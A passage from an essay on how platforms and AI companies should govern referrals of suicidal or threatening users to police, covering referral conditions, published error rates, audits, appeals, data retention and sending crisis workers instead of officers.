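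Cheon and colleagues left out public posts because people write them for others to read. Most of the conditions would still make sense on a social network.

| Condition for a referral | Strength | How it applies to a social media post |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Applies equally |
| Harm is imminent | Presumptive | Applies to a police visit, but a helpline message can come earlier |
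| An identifiable person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive | Applies to threats; in a suicidal post, the person at risk is usually the writer |
| A person decides from the facts, using published criteria | Required | Applies equally, and friends' replies may help |
| Police receive only risks to others | Recommended | Applies equally, since fear of police can silence people anywhere |
| The company sends only necessary information | Required | Needs extra care, because replies contain other people's information |
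| The state separately controls punishment for the words themselves | Recommended | Weaker for a public threat, which other people may have read |
| Users know the rules in advance and learn of a referral afterwards | Advance notice required, later notice recommended | Applies equally |

The main exception is for someone who is clearly preparing an attack but has named no target or date. Cheon and colleagues would allow a referral if the conversation shows concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, and a person has confirmed that the user intends to attack and could realistically do it. Whether this would have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter depends on messages that OpenAI is trying to keep sealed.

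The researchers compared these conditions with 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, collected in October 2026. They left out the condition about punishment, which only the state can meet. OpenAI came closest to meeting the others. It alone limited referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, and it alone stated that people decide whether to refer a case. In August 2025 it said it was not sending self-harm cases to the police. The other five companies don't rule out doing so in their documents.

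Even OpenAI's position is uncertain, because its privacy policy allows it to share data with governments for broader reasons, including protecting property. No company explained which of its documents takes priority. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the documents specifically about referrals. If the broader policies take priority instead, none of the six companies limits referrals to threats to life.

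No company required an identifiable target for a referral or listed the facts it uses to decide on one. None promised to tell users after reporting them, although five promised to notify users when a government asks for their data. Users may therefore be more likely to learn of a police request than of a report the company made on its own initiative.

Three of the researchers scored the documents themselves and initially agreed on 40 of 48 judgements, which is reasonable, but they had also written the guidelines they were applying. They studied what companies publish, which may differ from what company staff do. The documents' omission of deciding facts and later notice is still good evidence, because it doesn't depend on which document takes priority.

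### Publishing error rates

EU law requires large platforms to publish figures on the accuracy of their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in a new standard format, covering the second half of 2025. Facebook reported precision of 96%, recall of 52% and accuracy of 100%. The accuracy figure means little because the vast majority of posts break no rules.

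These figures combine every kind of moderation. In the first half of 2025, spam made up 46% of the posts and other ordinary content that Facebook removed in the EU, while suicide, self-injury and eating disorders made up 0.6%, so Facebook's suicide detector could be wrong most of the time without noticeably changing the overall precision. YouTube's figures are even harder to interpret, because it reports a recall of 0.15% for user posts and 99.96% for advertisements.

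Meta also reports how often it reverses automated decisions. The rate for Facebook and Instagram together was 4.1%, but the rates for ordinary Facebook posts ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined rate is presumably lower because it covers other kinds of automated action. Meta acknowledges that the rate is only a rough guide to errors, since some reversals don't correct mistakes and some mistakes are never reversed.

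A useful report would give separate figures for suicide flags and for each response, from helpline messages to police visits. Staff reviews already provide a rough estimate of precision, the share of flags that are correct. Recall, the share of real cases that the tool flags, is harder to estimate because somebody has to read posts the tool did not flag. If 0.01% of posts are real cases, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one, so a reliable estimate could require staff to read hundreds of thousands of posts by people the tool had not flagged. I would accept a rougher estimate to avoid that.

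### Outside audits

Published figures are of little use if nobody can check them. Trujillo and colleagues compared eight platforms' reports with a public EU database of individual moderation decisions and found problems with all eight. X reported taking 388,095 actions after users and organisations notified it of illegal content, but the database had no matching records. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, yet marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

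The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly independent audits. An auditor could test a suicide detector on examples the company hadn't seen, and check whether it works equally well in different languages. Halsband and Heinrichs also consider having public officials work alongside company staff, though they worry that this may intrude too far into a private business. Closer supervision would also give the state access to a company's most sensitive flags.

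An audit can show whether a tool finds what its operator is looking for, but not whether the operator should be looking for it. US immigration screening, for example, could pass an accuracy test and still punish people for lawful opinions. Auditors therefore need authority to examine a system's purpose as well as its error rate.

### Notice and appeal

People can't correct a flag they don't know about, and the Information Commissioner criticised Samaritans for not telling Twitter users that its app was monitoring them. Appeals also correct many mistaken automated decisions. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 20,069 appeals in the EU against removals under its suicide, self-injury and eating disorder rules, and restored 5,375 items. It also received 4,784 appeals after making posts about suicide or self-injury less visible, and reversed 3,285 (about 69%) of those decisions. People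 are more likely to appeal when they think the company is wrong, so these reversal rates overstate the overall error rate.

Meta's median time for deciding an appeal on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours. That is fast enough for restoring a removed post, but by then police may already have arrived, and a parent who has seen an alert can't forget it. Flags that go to police or parents therefore have to be checked carefully before they are sent.

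Telling someone immediately that the police are coming could make a crisis worse. Cheon and colleagues would have the company wait until the danger has passed to notify the person, and let it delay or omit this step if notice would obstruct an investigation. Once notified, the person could at least correct the record, which matters if a school or government agency keeps it for years.

### Limits on storage and reuse

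Deleting a flag protects people even if a less trustworthy organisation later takes over the system. No promise about the data can guarantee that protection. Prompt deletion would also have limited the leak of students' writing in Vancouver.

Deletion can also destroy evidence. The families in Tumbler Ridge need OpenAI's records to show what its reviewers knew, and a wrongly flagged student may need the original essay to prove it was harmless. One compromise is to keep a short record of the decision and store the text for a limited time, with access only for an appeal, an audit or a court case.

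Restrictions on reuse are harder to enforce once the police have the information. Cheon and colleagues propose that prosecutors should need a judge's approval before using a referred conversation to punish the user for the words themselves. They base this on a US law that stops prosecutors from using drug treatment records against a patient without consent or a court order. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules. This would preserve the emergency response while making people less afraid that a desperate message will lead to a conviction.

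### Sending someone other than the police

For people at risk of suicide, Cheon and colleagues recommend crisis support or emergency services instead of law enforcement. They cite research in which people hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared being forced into treatment. Sending a crisis worker instead of an armed officer also makes it less likely that a misunderstanding will lead to a shooting.

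Some towns have no crisis team working overnight, and a reviewer in another country may not know whom to call. The police may still have to attend if the person has a gun or is threatening someone else. A platform could keep a tested list of local crisis services and call the police only when no suitable team is available or there is a specific danger to others.

Sending a different responder doesn't remove every risk, because a nurse can also start an involuntary hospital stay, which carries the dangers researchers found in Allegheny County. Crisis teams would therefore need somewhere else to take people, or time to stay with them at home.
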